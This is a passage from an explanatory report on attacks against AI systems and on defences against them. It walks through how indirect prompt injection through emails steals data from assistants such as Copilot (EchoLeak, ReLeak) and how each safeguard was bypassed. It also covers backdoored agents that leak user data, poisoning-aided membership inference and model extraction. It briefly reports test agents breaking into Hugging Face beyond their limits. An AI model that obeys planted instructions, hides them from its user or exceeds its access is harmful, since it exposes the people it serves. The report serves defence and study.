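In all these attacks, someone outside the organisation chooses what the agent does. The operator may not know this is happening, but can usually still switch the agent off, delete its memories or cancel its credentials. Cline's developers regained control of their releases on the day of the attack. Under MITRE's definition, loss of control continues after the interference has stopped, and neither the Cline case nor any of the experiments above showed that.

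An agent can also exceed its limits without an attacker. In July 2026, agents from OpenAI's own security test broke into Hugging Face, and the published accounts do not attribute the break-in to poisoned data or planted instructions. The incident is evidence of how agents behave when their operators fail to contain them, but it reveals little about what an outsider could achieve by poisoning one.

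An attacker could hijack an agent and then lose control of what it does. The agent might, for example, install other agents that keep running after the attacker has gone. The altered version of Cline installed a second agent on users' machines, but there is no report that the second agent acted on its own, and users could remove it.

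## How do these attacks expose confidential business information?

A hijacked agent can do serious harm without running a destructive command, if it can read a company's files and send something to the attacker. Attackers can also recover data that developers used to train a model, or copy the model itself. The main things a company could lose are:

- customer records and internal documents, in the mailboxes, drives and databases that an assistant searches
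- credentials, such as the one that let an attacker publish software under Cline's name
- source code, in the repositories that coding agents read
- training data, parts of which can remain in a model's weights
- the model, which may have been expensive to build and which an attacker can study for weaknesses

### Three conditions for a leak

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data through an assistant: access to private data, exposure to content that an attacker can influence, and a way to communicate with the outside world. Removing any one of them blocks this kind of theft but usually means losing a useful feature.

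Companies can easily overlook the third condition, because an assistant can send data out without sending a message. When a browser loads a picture from the web, it sends the picture's address to the server hosting it, which can record the address. If the address includes a line from a confidential document, the server's owner can then read that line.

### A company email assistant

Suppose a wholesaler's assistant can search each employee's mailbox and the company's shared drive, and displays its answers in a browser. An outsider sends the sales manager what looks like routine correspondence from a supplier. One paragraph asks for the company's current discount rates to go into the address of a picture. The theft then runs as follows:

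1. The email arrives, and the manager doesn't open it.
2. Two days later, the manager asks the assistant what suppliers have written about prices.
3. The assistant's software searches for relevant material and adds the best matches to the model's input, including the outsider's email and the confidential price list.
4. The model follows the hidden instruction, an indirect prompt injection, and ends its summary with a picture whose address contains the discount rates.
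5. The browser tries to load the picture and so sends the rates to the attacker's server.

The manager sees a correct summary and perhaps a broken image. File permissions don't prevent the theft, because the assistant opens only files that the manager is allowed to read. The attack works only if the manager's question causes the software to retrieve the attacker's email, so an email about a subject that employees often ask about is more likely to succeed.

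### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, part of the company Aim Security, built a working attack of this kind on Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, published it for the team. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, explain how it got past three safeguards:

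| Safeguard | How the attack got past it |
|---|---|
| A classifier that looked for injected instructions | The email read like a request to its human recipient |
| A filter that removed outside links from Copilot's answers | The link used a less common notation that the filter missed |
| A browser rule that allowed pictures only from approved domains | The picture's address pointed to an approved Microsoft Teams service, which then contacted the attacker's server |

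The email also included an instruction for Copilot not to mention the email in its answer. The researchers called the attack "zero-click" because the employee did not have to open the email or click on anything, though the attack worked only if the employee asked Copilot a question that made it retrieve the email.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install, and the details became public on 11 June. The flaw had a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had used it maliciously. That assurance rests mainly on what Microsoft could see from its own systems, because customers would have had trouble noticing a theft that looked like a broken picture.

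EchoLeak was a test on a product in use, although Reddy and Gujral describe it as the first known case of prompt injection being "weaponized" to steal data from such a product. In a post about the disclosure, Willison (2025) treats it as less novel, an extended version of an attack already seen in a dozen products.

### ReLeak and other cases from 2026

The same team broke Copilot's defences again in 2026, after the network security company Cato Networks had bought Aim Security. Simonovich (2026), in *ReLeak*, announced three new zero-click attacks on 3 December. Each again began with an email that Copilot processed during an ordinary request. Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* describes three ways out for the data:

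- Copilot put the data in a picture's address, and Microsoft's search engine, Bing, fetched the picture.
- Copilot created a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file with the data in a link, and Microsoft's background software opened the link.
- Copilot ran code that contacted the attacker's server directly, from an environment that was supposed to have no outside connection.

The second route could work even after the employee had closed the chat, according to Punto Informatico's *ReLeak*. The researchers reported the flaws between 29 July and 20 August, and Microsoft repaired them between 17 September and 15 November. Cato said it knew of no affected customers.

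ReLeak was also a test on a product in use. It suggests that the repairs after EchoLeak blocked particular routes for taking data but didn't fix the underlying problem, which was that Copilot still couldn't reliably distinguish an outsider's instructions from its user's. Features such as file creation and code execution gave an attacker more ways to get data out.

ChatGPT had a similar problem. OpenAI had stopped an earlier attack by forbidding ChatGPT to add anything to a web address. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* reports that Zvika Babo, a researcher at the security company Radware, got around this with an email that supplied a ready-made address for each letter and digit. ChatGPT spelled out the stolen text by opening these addresses in order, without altering any of them. Leaking the name "Smith" would take five visits. Babo named the attack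 ZombieAgent, and OpenAI fixed the flaw in mid-December 2025.

Another security company, Varonis, found an attack that required only one click, on a link that opens an assistant with a request already filled in, much like the promotional "Summarize with AI" buttons that Microsoft found. The Hacker News' *Researchers Reveal Reprompt Attack Allowing Single-Click Data Exfiltration From Microsoft Copilot* (2026) explains that Copilot's safeguard against leaks covered only the first request, so the attackers told Copilot to do everything twice. The attack did not affect business customers of Microsoft 365 Copilot.

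SC Media's *SearchLeak vulnerability allows data theft from Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise* describes a later attack that those customers were vulnerable to. The attack could take data from a victim's mailbox and stored files, and it used Bing to reach the attacker's server, as one of the ReLeak attacks did.

In August 2026 Varonis reported a third case, in Rovo, an assistant made by the software company Atlassian. Rovo can read a company's project records and connected services such as Slack. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant* reports that an attacker could have used Rovo's own web-browsing agent to send this data out. In an audit trail, the theft would have looked like ordinary research. Microsoft and Atlassian have fixed all three flaws.

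### A model trained to leak

In all these cases, the attacker had to get instructions to the assistant while it was working. A backdoored model can already contain the instructions in its weights, so it needs only access to private data and a way to send that data out. A company could therefore lose data even if it blocked every suspicious email.

Zhang and Pei (2026), in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, tested this in the laboratory. Their attacker fine-tunes an open model, publishes it as a specialist assistant for a profession, and waits for people to download it. The trigger is a combination of ordinary words from that field. An assistant for dementia caregivers, for example, might be triggered by a question containing both "memory" and "care".

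When the trigger appears, the agent looks up the details it has stored about the user, such as their name, location and contact information. It encodes them and sends them to a website the attacker runs, in a request that looks like a documentation search. The agent also answers the user's question, so nothing seems wrong.

Zhang and Pei trained the backdoor into three open models with 7 to 20 billion parameters, using 2,500 examples for each trigger. They counted an attack as successful if the agent looked up the stored data and then sent a request to the attacker's server, which happened for 94.3% to 98.8% of questions containing the trigger. Triggers of two or more words activated the backdoor by mistake in at most 0.3% of ordinary questions, and the models' scores on a general test fell by less than 1%. All the user data was invented, and the agents ran in an isolated environment.

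The attacker's server can also influence the rest of the conversation. It might return a paragraph about how internet speeds vary by region and provider, which prompts the agent to ask the user about both. Zhang and Pei estimate that the attacker would collect about 7.8 of 10 personal details in five turns from a fully cooperative user. The estimate falls to 2.6 if there is only a 50% chance at each turn that the user continues and the trigger remains active. Both figures are calculated from separately measured rates, not observed in real conversations. They are also rough, because the formula published with them gives at most 6.5 details for the cooperative user.

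The attack works only if the company gives the model both stored user data and unrestricted access to the web. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) studies a less obvious way for data to leak out, through the lookups that computers make to translate a website's name into a numerical address.

### Was this record in the training data?

A model can also reveal information about its training data even when it has no files to search. The most basic attack is membership inference, in which someone who already has a record tries to find out whether developers trained the model on it. The answer can itself be sensitive. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with a certain disease, learning that a person's record was in the training data reveals that the person has the disease.

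An attacker can infer whether a model was trained on a particular record because models tend to be more confident about examples they trained on. In the standard method, the attacker trains many models of their own, half with the record and half without it, then checks which group the target model's confidence on that record resembles more closely.

*Truth Serum* (Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues, 2022) showed that planted examples can make it much easier to tell whether a particular record was in a model's training data. The attacker needs examples that make the model's response to the record depend more on whether the original was there. Correct copies of the record would not help, because the model would then be confident about it either way.

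A classifier that labels each record by a vote of its three nearest neighbours shows how. Suppose a patient's correct label is "high risk". The attacker plants a copy of the patient's record labelled "high risk", another copy labelled "low risk", and an almost identical record labelled "low risk". Then the attacker asks the classifier about the patient:

- If the real record was in the training data, the three nearest records are the real one and the two exact copies. "High risk" wins by two votes to one.
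- If it was not, the three nearest are all planted, and "low risk" wins by two votes to one.

If a poisoned model classifies by counting the votes of nearby training records, one query can reveal with certainty whether a particular record was in the training data, provided no other record is as close to the query. A similar attack works on neural networks, although they do not count votes. The attacker adds several copies of the record to the training data, all with the same wrong label. If the correctly labelled original is also there, it is an exception, and learning it changes the network noticeably.

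For one picture of a ship, the networks' confidence in "ship" without poisoning was 99.99% to 100% if they had trained on the picture and 99.98% to 100% if they had not, so the two cases were almost impossible to tell apart. With 16 mislabelled copies of the picture in the training data, confidence was 0.4% to 28.5% if the networks had also trained on the original and 0% to 2.4% if they had not.

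Tramèr and colleagues measured true-positive and false-positive rates for attacks on image classifiers. The true-positive rate is the share of training records the attacker correctly identifies, and the false-positive rate is the share of other records the attacker mistakes for training data. The first two rows of the table show attacks on particular records. In the third, the attacker supplied half of the training data and tried to expose everyone else's records, as one of two hospitals training a shared model might.

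| Test | True positives at 0.1% false positives, clean | The same, poisoned | False positives at 50% true positives, clean | The same, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen records, 10 image categories | 7% | 59% | 24% | 0.05% |
| Chosen records, 100 image categories | 22% | 69% | 2.5% | 0.025% |
| All other records, 10 image categories | 9% | 16% | 24% | 3% |

Reaching 59% required eight mislabelled copies of each chosen picture, about 0.03% of the training data. Suppose an attacker checks 10,000 people, 100 of whom are in the training data. With poisoning, the attacker would correctly identify 59 and wrongly identify about 10, so roughly 86% of the identifications would be right. Without poisoning, the attacker would correctly identify only 7 and still wrongly identify about 10.

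Records that seemed safe before poisoning lost the most privacy. For the 5% of pictures that were hardest to identify without poisoning, four mislabelled copies raised the attack's true-positive rate from 0.1% to 43%. The attacker also doesn't need an exact copy of the record. When the attacker had only a similar picture, the true-positive rate fell by a factor of less than 1.6.

In the experiments, attacking 250 pictures at once, with up to 4,000 planted copies in total, lowered the classifier's accuracy from 92% to 88%. An attack on one person would be much harder to notice. These were laboratory tests on small image classifiers, so the rates do not carry over directly to current language models.

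### Extracting secrets and missing details

Poisoning can also help an attacker extract text that a language model has memorised. Tramèr and colleagues hid a six-digit number in a collection of Wikipedia articles, trained a model on it, and ranked all million possible numbers by how likely the model considered each one. They measured the leak as

exposure = log₂(number of possible secrets) − log₂(rank of the true secret)

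Each additional bit of exposure halves the number of guesses an attacker needs. Blind guessing would take about 500,000 attempts on average. Using the trained model reduced this to a median of 9,018 (6.8 bits of exposure). After the researchers planted 64 sentences in the training text, the median fell to 230 (12.1 bits). This kind of search can find short secrets such as bank card PINs and door codes, but it can find a long random password only if the model has memorised it far more strongly.

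Model inversion uses a model's outputs to reconstruct unknown features of its training data, such as a person's face. In attribute inference, a closely related attack, the attacker knows most of someone's record and tries to infer a missing detail. When Tramèr and colleagues tried to infer gender in a standard dataset of personal records, poisoning made the true-positive rate 30 times higher.

### Tampered base models

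Many companies download an open model and fine-tune it on their own documents. An attacker who altered that model beforehand can use it to steal the documents, even if the company keeps its training data private and trains on its own machines. In *Privacy Backdoors*, Feng and Tramèr (2024) built such models in the laboratory and reconstructed individual fine-tuning examples from them.

The basic arithmetic of training makes this possible. Suppose one unit in the network multiplies an input *x* by its weights *w* and adds up the results. When the company trains on *x*, the weights become

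*w*′ = *w* − η · *g* · *x*

where η is the learning rate and *g* is a single number that depends on the error. The change in the weights is therefore a scaled copy of the input. If the input is (3, 1, 2), the weights might move by (0.03, 0.01, 0.02). The attacker published the original weights, so anyone who lets the attacker see the new ones also reveals the difference.

In an ordinary model, thousands of examples change the same weights, so their individual effects are hard to separate. An attacker can instead set up a unit that responds to very few inputs, stores a copy of one in its weights, and then stops responding, so that later training doesn't overwrite the copy. A company that publishes its fine-tuned model could therefore also publish some of its private data.

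Some developers train with differential privacy, which adds noise and limits how much any one record can affect the model. They often accept a loose guarantee because known attacks reveal much less than it allows. Feng and Tramèr found that a tampered base model can bring leakage close to that limit, so a loose guarantee is unsafe when the base model comes from an untrustworthy source.

A separate paper also titled *Privacy Backdoors* (2024) has the more modest aim of making membership inference on the fine-tuning data more precise. Its tampered models do this for both image and language models. The paper notes that published checksums, like those for image datasets, would expose altered copies of a well-known model.

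### Copying a model through its answers

In model extraction, an attacker sends a model many inputs, records its answers and uses them to build a copy. Some simple models can be copied exactly. The cat-and-dog classifier described earlier, for example, computes its score as a weighted sum of 10,000 pixels. If it reports that score, an attacker can send a picture that is black except for one white pixel, and the score is that pixel's weight. After 10,000 such pictures, one for each pixel, the attacker has every weight in the model.

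Deep networks are much harder to copy exactly, so attackers usually train a new network to imitate the original's answers. Papernot and colleagues built their substitute for MetaMind's classifier this way, and the researchers who got past Proofpoint's email protection built their copy the same way.

Both teams then used the copy to find inputs that would fool the real system. The system's operator never sees the attempts that fail on the copy. The copy can be quite inaccurate and still serve this purpose, because the two models only need to make some of the same mistakes. A rival who wanted to sell the copy would need it to match the original on most inputs.

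## Which defences work against adversarial inputs?

Keeping a model's weights secret gives only partial protection, because an attacker can build a copy and use it to find inputs that fool the original. Other defences make the model itself harder to fool. Vassilev and colleagues name three that have withstood strong attacks: adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification. All three take extra computing time and usually make the model somewhat less accurate on ordinary inputs.

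### Training on attacks

In adversarial training, developers attack the model while they train it and teach it the correct labels for the altered inputs. Mądry and colleagues write this as a min-max problem:

minimise over θ the average of [ the maximum of *L*(θ, *x* + δ, *y*) over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ]

The maximum inside the brackets is the attacker's problem from earlier, and the developer's problem is to choose weights θ that keep the loss low even then. Training works on both in turn:

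1. Take a batch of training images with their correct labels.
2. Attack each image with projected gradient descent, using the network's current weights.
3. Compute the loss on the altered images, still with their correct labels, and adjust the weights to reduce it.
4. Take the next batch and attack it afresh, because the weights have changed.

The third step treats the altered images as fixed, although the most damaging change to an image depends on the network's weights. Danskin's theorem justifies this shortcut if the loss is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum. Neither condition holds exactly for a real network, but the loss under attack still fell steadily in the experiments.

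The cat-and-dog classifier from earlier shows what this training changes. An attacker lowered its score for a cat by 2, from +1.5 to −0.5, by changing each of 10,000 pixels by 0.02. Doubling every weight would not help, since the score would rise to 3 and the attacker's shift to 4. But suppose 1,000 of the pixels contribute 1.2 of the original 1.5. If training sets all the other weights to zero, the score is 1.2 and the attacker can lower it by only 0.2. The classifier now resists the attack, but it no longer uses the evidence in the other 9,000 pixels.

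The attack used in training has to be strong. When Mądry and colleagues trained with the single-step method at larger limits, the networks learned to handle that method's altered images but had no resistance to multi-step attacks. The network also has to be large enough. Small networks trained against the strong attack learned nothing useful and gave every image the same label.

Adversarial training takes a lot of computation. On small colour photographs, Mądry and colleagues used seven attack steps per image, and each step takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step, so the total was roughly eight times the usual amount. Developers often use fewer steps on larger images. *Generalist++* (2025) cut the number from ten to three for ImageNet, a standard collection of more than a million photographs. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026)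 used four hardened ImageNet classifiers, three of which had each gone through the collection 300 times with three attack steps per image, which takes about as much computation as 1,200 ordinary passes.

Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on unaltered images. Mądry and colleagues' network scored 95.2% on unaltered photographs after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training. A white-box attack, which uses the network's weights, cut the hardened network's accuracy to 45.8%. Attacks without access to the weights were much less effective. Accuracy was 64.2% against images built on a separately trained copy of the hardened network and 86.0% against images built on an ordinary network, close to the score without any attack.

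### The best scores so far

Researchers compare hardened classifiers by robust accuracy, the share of test images that a classifier still labels correctly after an attack. The main public leaderboard, RobustBench, runs the same set of four attacks, called AutoAttack, on the models it lists. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared its entries with ordinary classifiers in July 2026. These were the best scores for robust accuracy at that time, with changes to each pixel value limited to 8 or 4 of the 255 grey levels:

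| Test images | Limit | Robust accuracy | Same model, unaltered images | Best ordinary model, unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 categories) | 8 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 categories) | 8 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet (1,000 categories) | 4 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.0% |

All three records date from 2024, and the leaderboard has no newer entries, so better models may exist elsewhere. Scores on CIFAR-10 had been rising, from 44.04% for a 2017 network trained by the method of Mądry and colleagues to 65.87% for the best entry in late 2020. The current record holder still mislabels a quarter of these small pictures under changes that people can hardly see.

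### A guarantee from random noise

Adversarial training does not prove that a classifier is robust, so one that withstands every known attack may still fail against a new one. A certified defence guarantees that no attack up to a stated size will succeed, whatever method the attacker uses. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved such a guarantee for a method that also works on large networks.

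Randomised smoothing builds on an existing classifier *f*. It makes many copies of the input image, adds different random noise to each, runs *f* on all of them and outputs the most common label. The noise changes each pixel value independently by an amount drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Let *p*A be the probability that *f* gives a noisy copy the most common label, A, and *p*B the probability that it gives the runner-up, B.

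An attacker who changes the picture by δ, with L2 size *r*, moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by a distance *r*. If *r* is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so the labels that *f* gives cannot change much. The guarantee comes from working out the most they could change:

1. The two clouds differ only along the direction of the attacker's change. Along that line, each is a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and their centres are *r* apart.
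2. In the worst case for the defender, *f* gives the label A to every copy behind some cut-off on this line and to none beyond it, because moving forward then loses as much of A as possible. For A to have probability *p*A before the attack, the cut-off must lie σΦ⁻¹(*p*A) ahead of the original picture. Here Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse.
3. The attack moves the centre *r* closer to the cut-off, so the probability of A falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*A) − *r*/σ).
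4. In the worst case for B, *f* gives that label to the copies furthest ahead, and its probability rises to Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*B) + *r*/σ).
5. A remains the most common label as long as Φ⁻¹(*p*A) − *r*/σ is greater than Φ⁻¹(*p*B) + *r*/σ.

Solving the last condition for *r* shows that the label cannot change if *r* is smaller than

*R* = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(*p*A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*B))

Suppose σ = 0.5, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, and *f* labels 90% of the noisy copies "cat" and 10% "dog". Since Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28, the radius is 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values. An attacker who spreads a change of size 0.64 evenly over them can alter each by 0.64 / √150,528 = 0.0017, which is about 0.4 of a grey level and about 1/300 of σ.

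Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from these two probabilities alone. Within the radius, the guarantee holds against attackers who know everything about the model and against future attack methods.

It guarantees only that the label stays the same, so the label can still be wrong. It also doesn't cover changes beyond the radius, and many realistic ones are far beyond it. Changing every value by 4 grey levels, as the ImageNet leaderboard allows, has an L2 size of about 6.1, almost ten times the radius in the example. A sticker covering 50 by 50 pixels that alters each value by half its range has a size of 43. Turning or cropping a picture can also be a very large change by this measure, even if it looks minor to a person.

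The software can only estimate the two probabilities, so the guarantee carries a small risk of error. In the 2019 experiments, certifying one ImageNet photograph took 100,000 noisy copies and 110 seconds, with at most a 0.1% chance that the stated radius was too large. The best classifier for a radius of 0.5 gave both the correct label and a guarantee of at least that radius for 49% of the photographs, and the best for a radius of 3 did so for 12%.

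Labelling a picture without certifying it takes far fewer copies. With 100 copies, one classifier took 0.15 seconds per photograph but gave no answer for 12% of them because the vote was too close. An attacker might exploit this by altering pictures to bring the vote close to a tie, so that the system often gives no answer.

Later researchers have strengthened the method. Vassilev and colleagues describe a version that uses an image generator to remove the noise, then a standard, highly accurate classifier. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) covers other kinds of noise, which give guarantees for differently shaped sets of changes to the input. It also covers negative results about what smoothing can achieve.

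Formal verification analyses the network itself. One approach calculates, layer by layer, the range of values that allowed changes to a picture could produce, and checks whether the correct label scores highest throughout that range. Unlike smoothing, it has no sampling error. But the ranges tend to widen at each layer, so the method may fail to certify a picture that is safe. Exact methods avoid this problem, but by 2019 they had not scaled beyond moderate-sized networks. In 2025, Vassilev and colleagues still listed computational demands and lack of scalability as the main obstacles.

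### Cleaning and detecting inputs

Retraining a large model is expensive, so many researchers have tried to protect existing models by processing their inputs. An input cleaner might blur, compress or redraw a picture to remove the perturbation before classification. A detector is meant to recognise altered pictures so that the system can reject them or pass them to a person.

Input cleaning and detection both work better against attackers who don't know about them. An attacker who knows about the cleaner can treat it and the classifier as one large model and attack that. A detector is also a classifier, so an attacker can search for a change that fools it and the main classifier at once. Vassilev and colleagues report that Carlini and Wagner got past ten detection methods, and that later work found that detecting adversarial inputs is as hard as classifying them correctly.

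Some input cleaners appeared to resist even attackers with full knowledge, but only because they hid the gradient. Suppose a cleaner rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 16 grey levels. A tiny change to one pixel then usually doesn't change the output, so the gradient is zero and a gradient-based attack has no direction to follow. Adversarial inputs still exist, because changing pixels by several levels can push many of them over a rounding threshold.

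Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, identified three ways in which defences hide the gradient and found a way around each:

| How the defence hides the gradient | How the attacker recovers it |
|---|---|
| A step such as rounding makes it zero, missing or wrong | Run the defence normally, but replace that step with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient |
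| Random changes to the input or network make it vary from run to run | Average the gradient over many random draws, as attackers do for road signs |
| A long chain of repeated processing makes it vanish or explode | Rewrite the problem so that the search does not have to pass through the chain |

"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" re-examined nine defences accepted by a leading machine-learning conference in 2018. All nine claimed to withstand attackers with full knowledge of the system, and none offered a mathematical guarantee. Seven relied on hidden gradients. The paper's attacks completely defeated six of these, reducing accuracy to between 0% and 9%, and partly defeated the seventh, which kept 55%. The attacks stayed within the limits set by each defence's creators.

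The other two defences were forms of adversarial training. The one by Mądry and colleagues kept an accuracy of 47%, in line with the original claims. The other kept 15%, even though attackers could change the inputs only half as much.

Athalye and colleagues also listed five warning signs of a hidden gradient:

- a single-step attack works better than a multi-step one
- an attack without access to the model works better than one with full access
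- some images survive even when the attacker may change them without limit
- random guessing finds adversarial inputs that the gradient search missed
- raising the limit on changes does not raise the success rate

Each of these signs suggests that the attack is failing for a reason other than the classifier's strength. Researchers began to treat a defence as sound if it showed none of them. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn against this in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, because some defences that add random noise hide the gradient without showing the usual signs.

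### Testing with adaptive attacks

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it faces. Testing a new defence only with older attacks shows little, because its inventors have usually adjusted it until those attacks fail. The inventors also have a harder task than the attacker, because they must rule out every attack within the limit to support their claim, while a critic needs only one that works. Vassilev and colleagues describe a later re-examination in which adaptive attacks defeated 13 more published defences.

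Adaptive testing takes expert work on each defence, so the results are hard to compare. RobustBench therefore uses standard attacks, and restricts the kinds of model it accepts to keep those attacks reliable. In late 2020, these attacks reduced four published defences on its CIFAR-10 list to a robust accuracy between 0% and 1.35%, compared with 0% for an ordinary network. A high score is weaker evidence than a low one, because an attack designed for that model might still lower it.

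### Defences for language models

Developers also train language models to resist attacks. For indirect prompt injection, they write or generate examples in which a document contains a planted instruction, and train the model to carry out the user's request and ignore the planted instruction. For jailbreaks, they pair disguised harmful requests with refusals. People or other models then search for attacks that still work, and the developers add these to the training data.

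This resembles adversarial training for images, but the attacker's part of the problem is much harder to solve. An image attack can follow a gradient, and each pixel may change only by a limited amount. A planted instruction can be any text of any length, and words can't be changed in small steps as pixel values can. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that refused a request containing a forbidden term but answered when the term appeared as a picture made of keyboard characters. The meaning was identical, so measuring the change in meaning would not have flagged the input as unusual.

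Attack success rates varied widely between models in the public competition run by Dziemian and colleagues, which suggests that training makes a real difference. But even against the most resistant model, 0.5% of attempts succeeded. At that rate, an attacker who made 200 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

An input classifier is a separate model that reads incoming text and blocks anything that looks like an attack. Developers can update it without retraining the main model. Because attacks are rare, most of the messages it blocks can be harmless. Suppose a company's assistant reads 100,000 emails a month, ten of which contain planted instructions. A classifier that catches 95% of attacks but wrongly flags 1% of ordinary emails would block nine or ten attacks and about 1,000 harmless emails. Raising the threshold for blocking would reduce false alarms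 but let more attacks through.

Attackers can also write text that the classifier classifies as normal, as the EchoLeak researchers did. In adaptive testing in 2025 and 2026, attacks got past most of the language-model defences examined, including some that had performed well against fixed collections of attacks. Organisations therefore still have to limit what a model can do after a successful attack, for example by restricting its permissions.

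### Do robustness and accuracy conflict in principle?

Image classifiers hardened against adversarial inputs are almost always less accurate on unaltered images, but researchers disagree about whether this loss is unavoidable. Bunzel cites a theoretical analysis by Tsipras and colleagues (2019) that concludes it is.

Suppose a classifier can use one strong feature, with a value of +1 or −1, that gives the right answer 90% of the time. It can also use 10,000 weak features, each of which averages 0.02 in the correct direction with a standard deviation of 1. The sum of the weak features averages 200 in the correct direction with a standard deviation of 100, so it gives the right answer 97.7% of the time. But an attacker who can shift each feature by 0.04 changes that average from +200 to −200, and accuracy falls to 2.3%. A shift that small cannot reverse the strong feature, which remains right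 90% of the time. Any classifier that uses the weak features to exceed 90% accuracy on ordinary inputs will fall below 90% under attack.

Real photographs may not be like this. If pictures from different categories always differ by more than twice the attacker's limit, a classifier could label every picture correctly, even under attack. People come close to this when perturbations are small, since they still recognise a slightly altered picture of a cat as a cat. Training might still fail to find such a classifier from a limited number of examples. Bunzel also cites Pang and colleagues (2022), who argue that a better definition of robustness could reconcile it with accuracy.

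Measurements don't settle whether making a classifier more robust must make it less accurate. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet classifiers and found that the more accurate ones were generally easier to fool. But the best hardened classifiers have become both more accurate and more robust. Between the 2017 network and the current CIFAR-10 record, accuracy on unaltered images rose from about 87% to 93.6%, and robust accuracy rose from 44% to 75%. Much of the early loss in accuracy therefore came from the methods, data and networks of the time.

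Part of the accuracy gap between hardened and ordinary classifiers remains. Bunzel compared 184 hardened classifiers with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design and found an average loss of 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points, depending on the test. Only two hardened classifiers did better than their ordinary counterparts, both by about 0.4 points. The comparisons use published scores from different training procedures, so leads this small are weak evidence that hardening improved accuracy. A company that chooses a hardened classifier today will usually lose some accuracy, even if the loss is not theoretically necessary.

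### Are small perturbations the right test?

Nearly all the scores above come from tests that limit how much each pixel may change. Real attackers have no such limit, and the evidence suggests that they often use cruder methods. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study by Apruzzese and colleagues of a commercial detector for phishing pages, which are fake websites that collect passwords. Among 4,600 pages that the detector had marked as uncertain, the researchers found 100 adversarial inputs. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images instead of computing a perturbation. However, the sample may understate how often attackers compute perturbations, because a page that made the detector confidently wrong would not have been marked as uncertain.

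Face recognition has a similar record. In the second half of 2020, ID.me, which checks identities for US state agencies, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its system with masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people. A high score on a small-perturbation test would be weak evidence of how a system handles any of these.

Researchers test defences with a fixed limit on pixel changes because everyone agrees on the correct label when the change is too small to see, and because the limit makes results comparable. RobustBench adds that networks hardened against such changes have other uses, such as making a model's decisions easier to interpret. Mądry and colleagues regarded the pixel limit as a starting point and called for research into broader measures of how similar two images look to a person.

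A classifier that resists one kind of small input change may not resist another kind, or a slightly larger change. Mądry and colleagues trained a handwritten-digit network against L∞ changes. It also withstood fairly large L2 changes, but its accuracy dropped sharply when L∞ changes slightly exceeded the limit used in training. Athalye and colleagues note that training on L∞ attacks generally gives only limited protection under other norms. *Auto-ART* (2026) tests classifiers under three norms and several limits, and argues that this exposes worst-case failures that testing under a single norm would miss.

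A poor score is therefore more informative than a good one. A classifier that fails under invisible changes is unlikely to be safe against an attacker who can make visible ones, although other parts of the system can compensate, as the memory for traffic signs did in some cars. A good score doesn't show how the classifier would handle a sticker, a mask or a cropped logo, so an operator who expects those attacks has to test for them directly.

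## Can poisoned data or a hidden backdoor be detected and removed?

Operators can test a classifier against stickers or masks they expect, but they can't test for an unknown trigger that way. Defenders can try to stop poisoning by screening the data before training, looking for anomalies during training, or examining the finished model. A company that downloads a finished model can do only the last of these.

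### Provenance and filtering

With good provenance records, developers can train only on sources they trust. If a source later turns out to be poisoned, they can trace which datasets and models used it. But neither a good record nor a matching hash protects against a dishonest supplier. Training only on trusted sources would also leave developers of large language models with far less text than they now use.

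Filters examine the content of the data. A perplexity filter discards very unpredictable text, such as random characters and many odd trigger phrases. It would probably miss the poison that Sun and colleagues planted in fine-tuning data, because they designed it to read naturally. They had one language model write each poisoned answer and another rate how well the inserted word fitted, repeating this for up to three rounds.

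Even an excellent filter may only make the attack harder. Suppose an attacker needs 250 poisoned documents in the training data, as in the gibberish experiments, and a filter catches 99% of them. The attacker then has to plant 25,000, which is a serious obstacle for someone posting comments by hand but less of one for someone who controls thousands of web pages. Attackers can also rewrite their documents to get past the filter, and if that lowers the catch rate to 50%, they need to plant only 500.

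Filters also flag some clean text by mistake. If this one wrongly flags 0.1% of a billion clean documents, the developer discards a million of them. That loss may not matter much, but people could not realistically check all the flagged documents by hand. At a minute each, it would take one person more than eight years of full-time work, and only 24,750 of the flagged documents, about 2.4%, would be poisoned.

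### Outliers inside the network

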